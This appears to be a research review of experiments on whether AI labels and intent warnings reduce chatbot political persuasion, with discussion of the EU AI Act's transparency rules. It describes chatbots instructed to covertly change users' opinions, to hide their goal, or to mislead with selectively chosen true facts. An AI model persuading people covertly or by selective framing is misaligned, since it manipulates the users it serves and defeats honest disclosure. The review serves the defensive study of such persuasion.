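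Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and its server received no data on who had seen which notice. The first group saw no notice. The second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying their partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group's card also stated which position the chatbot would argue for, quoted part of its instructions and disclosed that it had orders to hide its goal. Their banner warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

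| Notice | Participants | Shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent warning | 497 | 6.3 |

After adjustment for participants' initial attitudes, the label changed the persuasion effect by 0.06 points (90 percent interval −1.97 to 2.08). The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change under 3.7 points as negligible, so this equivalence test supports the claim that the label had almost no effect.

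The added warning reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3), with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies. Warned participants wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice, so the reduction was not simply a result of their leaving early.

Their other answers fit the persuasion knowledge model. They scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to influence them, and they reported arguing back more in their heads. In the chat, 15.5 percent used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in either of the other groups. They were not significantly angrier than people who saw only the label. However, participants answered the questions about awareness and counterarguing after giving their final opinion, so the data can't show that these reactions caused the resistance.

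The warning told participants the chatbot's purpose, its method and that it had been instructed to hide its goal, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these three details. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal may well put people off more than learning that it has one. Some participants may also have reported less change in their opinions because they didn't want to look easily led. The researchers did not measure opinions again later, which would have helped to show whether the difference was real and lasting.

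### Why the label failed, and where it might not

Between 98 and 99 percent of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, so at most about one person in fifty could have learned this from the label. In the group with no notice, 29.5 percent remembered seeing an AI label, although they had not been shown one.

The result is therefore convincing for chatbots that people recognise as chatbots, but much less informative about posts in a social media feed, where readers may assume that a person is speaking. Labels on written policy messages also made little difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. But in the COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues, people changed their minds more when they thought they were talking with a human, so a label that corrects a false belief about the source could reduce persuasion. Such a label might matter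 most for invented personal stories, such as those the Zurich researchers posted on Reddit.

The distinction matters for European law. Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after the experiment ended. It requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. CADE's *EU AI Act transparency obligations take effect on 2 August* lists two further duties. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must make the output identifiable as AI-generated, and organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes or certain content of public interest must disclose it.

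People must receive this information clearly and accessibly, no later than when they first encounter the system or its output, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A later amendment postponed only a few duties, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. One transition period gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

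Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose that a chatbot has been set up to change people's opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to be recognisable as such and to name their sponsor. Those rules do not cover chatbots. A similar duty for persuasive chatbots would add the information that made a difference in the experiment. The existing label would remain useful where people might mistake a machine for a person.

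### A short general warning

The warning in the British experiment relied on the chatbot's actual instructions, which only its operator can supply. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a notice that anyone could write. It explained in a few sentences that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate", and may present information selectively.

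The two experiments had 3,208 American participants. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, on subjects such as gun purchases and the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each participant's initial position, and the researchers randomly chose which side it would argue for when a participant started near the middle. One group in the second experiment saw the general warning and also learned which answer the AI would argue for.

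Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 percent (interval 36.8 to 59.5). In the second experiment, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. Each estimate had an interval from roughly zero to seven points, so one warning could still be considerably better than the other.

The 48.1 percent figure is less certain than its interval suggests. In points, the overall reduction was only 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that unwarned participants moved on average. The percentage and point calculations weight the two experiments and their topics differently, and the 8.42 average is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3).

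Another problem would have the opposite effect, making the percentage reduction look too small. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has persuaded them. Since the AI usually argued against the participant's starting view, this drift counted as persuasion with or without a warning. It is safe to conclude that the warning worked, but "about half" is a rough estimate.

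General trust in AI fell 0.8 points more on a 100-point scale among warned participants than among the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval rules out an extra drop of much more than 2 points. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. The result does show that the warning didn't put people off AI altogether, but people can keep their general trust in AI and still discount everything it tells them in one conversation, whether true or false.

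*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested two warnings about AI. Participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, written with ChatGPT. Some first read a passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and make things up. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it can make mistakes, had no significant effect on either trust or influence.

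The results may differ because Spearing's passage dealt with errors, while Orchinik and Rand's warning also mentioned an intention to persuade. That would fit the persuasion knowledge model. But one study used an article and the other used conversations, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

### Discernment or blanket resistance

As with training, a warning might make people resist a misleading chatbot only because it makes them resist every chatbot that argues for something.

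Neither of the two main studies can separate these effects, because neither compared accurate with misleading persuaders. Many of the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so there was often no correct direction for opinions to move. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had AI models fact-check the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims, but they didn't assign some participants to an accurate chatbot and others to an inaccurate one. Conversations with more false claims may also have differed in topic or length, so fact-checking alone can't show how the warning affected each kind of argument.

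An experiment could answer the question by using claims known to be true or false. Half the participants would talk with a chatbot that argues for a true claim they doubt, and half with one that argues for a false claim. Half of each group would see a warning. The researchers would then measure how much beliefs changed in each of the four groups. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers.

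| | Shift towards true claims | Shift towards false claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Warning, blanket resistance | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Warning, discerning resistance | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The warning halves the average persuasion effect in both the second and third rows. In the second, people lose as much good information as bad, while in the third they keep most of the good and reject most of the bad. Readers of a study that reports only the average could not tell which had happened.

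The researchers should also ask people how confident they are that each claim is true, and use the ratings to draw ROC curves, because, as with headlines, the gap between the average shifts can change even when people have only become more cautious.

An argument can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told an AI to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. The AI still increased belief in them, though it was much less effective than an AI arguing against them. It could mislead people by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A good test of warnings would therefore include a chatbot that uses true facts to support a false conclusion, because people who check only the individual facts would miss the deception.

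### The closest experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have tested chatbot persuasion, both true and false, with and without a warning about the chatbot's intent. Several come close, with mixed results.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) has the closest design. Its 419 participants judged answers to questions that were accurate, slightly false or badly false, with or without a warning of possible inaccuracies. Warned participants were better at recognising the false answers, and their belief in the accurate ones did not fall significantly. The warning therefore seems to have helped people tell accurate answers from false ones, at least when the answers were short and written. But it warned only about mistakes, and no chatbot tried to win an argument or reply to objections.

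In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, a use of persuasion that most people would consider useful. Confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points in the standard version. It fell by 9.1 points in another group of 132 people, who were told beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true.

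The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss of persuasive effect, and the warning could have reduced the effect by anywhere from zero to about 6 points. However, the researchers put the probability that at least half the effect remained at 97 percent or more. The warning therefore probably reduced persuasion less than the one in the British experiment, which roughly halved the shift.

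If that difference is real, it may be because strong evidence still persuades people who are on their guard. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, its effect fell to 3.8 points. But the warned participants also read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", which may have weakened the warning. The experiment also had no chatbot arguing for a false theory, so it doesn't show whether the warning would have protected people from one.

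People can learn to distrust a bad AI adviser from experience, without a warning label. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first experiment, they learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 95 percent of participants if it had been right on the first four, and 61 percent if it had been wrong on all four.

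People who had learned to distrust the adviser seem to have mostly resisted its arguments whether they were true or false. On the last question, the adviser argued for the truth with some participants and for a falsehood with others. Those who distrusted it were no better than those who trusted it at accepting its true arguments and rejecting its false ones, and on one of the two measures they were worse. The result is tentative because it comes from 123 people, split into three groups, who each answered one final question.

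All participants had also read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. When the researchers repeated the experiment without revealing the correct answers, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 89 percent of participants on the last question, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90 percent. A mild, general warning evidently didn't help people notice which adviser was unreliable.

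People did better when they had some knowledge to draw on. They had felt unsure about the last question but had answered the first confidently. On the first question, averaged over both experiments, the adviser persuaded 84 percent of the people it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57 percent when it argued for a falsehood. A warning may therefore improve discernment only when people know enough about the subject to judge the argument. On unfamiliar subjects, a warned person can do little except resist every argument or none.

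In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 people either spent about 15 minutes on a game in which they played a language model in training, or watched a video on the history of AI. They then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42 percent lower after the game than after the video, but the interval for that reduction runs from 1 to 66 percent.

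Persuasion fell in all three situations, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate. They see some signs of discernment, because among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause than the control group did. But that comparison leaves out everyone who refused, involves few people and uses money that participants knew they would not really lose.

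### Habituation

All the warnings in these experiments were new to the people who read them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect may weaken as people get used to such warnings. No study has yet tested the same warning over many conversations.

Even in their experiment, where participants had to stay on the card for ten seconds, only 79 percent of the warned group remembered the warning. The researchers estimate that the warning reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who took it in. If only a fifth of everyday users took it in, the average reduction would be about 1.7 points. This calculation assumes that the warning does nothing for people who don't remember it, which may be too pessimistic, but it shows how much the warning's effect depends on people reading it.

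A general warning on every chatbot would probably lose its effect fastest, because it would usually appear when there was no persuasion to resist. Political conversations with chatbots are rare, and people who saw a political warning every time they asked for a recipe would have good reason to stop reading it. A notice shown only on chatbots meant to persuade would be more informative, but somebody would have to identify those chatbots.

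### Dishonest disclosures

Operators are the obvious people to identify AI persuasion, but they have a strong reason not to. In the British experiment, the warning halved the persuasion effect and harmed the campaign's reputation. Warned participants found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it than people who saw only the AI label, with differences of about a third of a point on seven-point scales.

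A campaign could also comply with a disclosure rule and still mislead people. It might say its chatbot helps people understand a policy, which could be literally true even if the chatbot mentions only the advantages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that purpose disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare a notice with the chatbot's instructions, as the participants in their experiment could. A mismatch would be harder to detect if a company had trained the preference into the model, because the instructions might then look harmless.

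Fraudsters and foreign propagandists will not disclose their purpose even if the law requires it. If honest campaigns all carry warnings, people might come to trust chatbots without them. None of these experiments tested this, but a future experiment easily could by showing people several chatbots, only some of which disclose their purpose.

General warnings avoid this problem because a school, news organisation or platform can give them without the operator's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as the specific one. If larger experiments confirm this result, general warnings could replace specific ones when operators don't cooperate.

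### The loss of useful persuasion

Chatbots can also persuade people to give up a false belief or donate to a good cause. If a warning makes people resist accurate and misleading persuasion alike, its value depends on how much of the persuasion they encounter is misleading.

Suppose people have 100 persuasive conversations, each of which would move them 12 points, and a warning halves every shift. If 5 of the conversations are misleading and the other 95 are accurate, the warning prevents 30 points of misleading persuasion and 570 points of accurate persuasion. It is worth having only if a point of misleading persuasion does more than 19 times as much harm as a point of accurate persuasion does good. If half the conversations are misleading, the warning is worth having if the harm per point is greater than the benefit per point.

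This is a reason to put warnings where misleading persuasion is common or especially harmful, such as on requests for money from strangers, rather than on every chatbot. A warning that helped people distinguish misleading messages from accurate ones would be useful in many more places, so the missing experiment matters for policy as well as psychology.

An honest health agency that disclosed its chatbot's purpose might lose some goodwill as well as some influence. It might lose less than the British experiment suggests, because the card in that experiment revealed an instruction to hide the goal, and an honest agency would have given no such instruction. Researchers could test this by comparing a chatbot that announces its own purpose with one whose hidden purpose someone else reveals.

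Correcting specific falsehoods avoids most of this loss, because it gives people a reason to reject one claim without casting doubt on the rest. In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a correction after the misleading article reduced its influence, and a correction combined with the earlier passage about AI's faults eliminated it. But someone has to know what the false claim was and reach the people who read it. That is feasible for an article that thousands of people have seen, but much harder for one person's private conversation with a chatbot.
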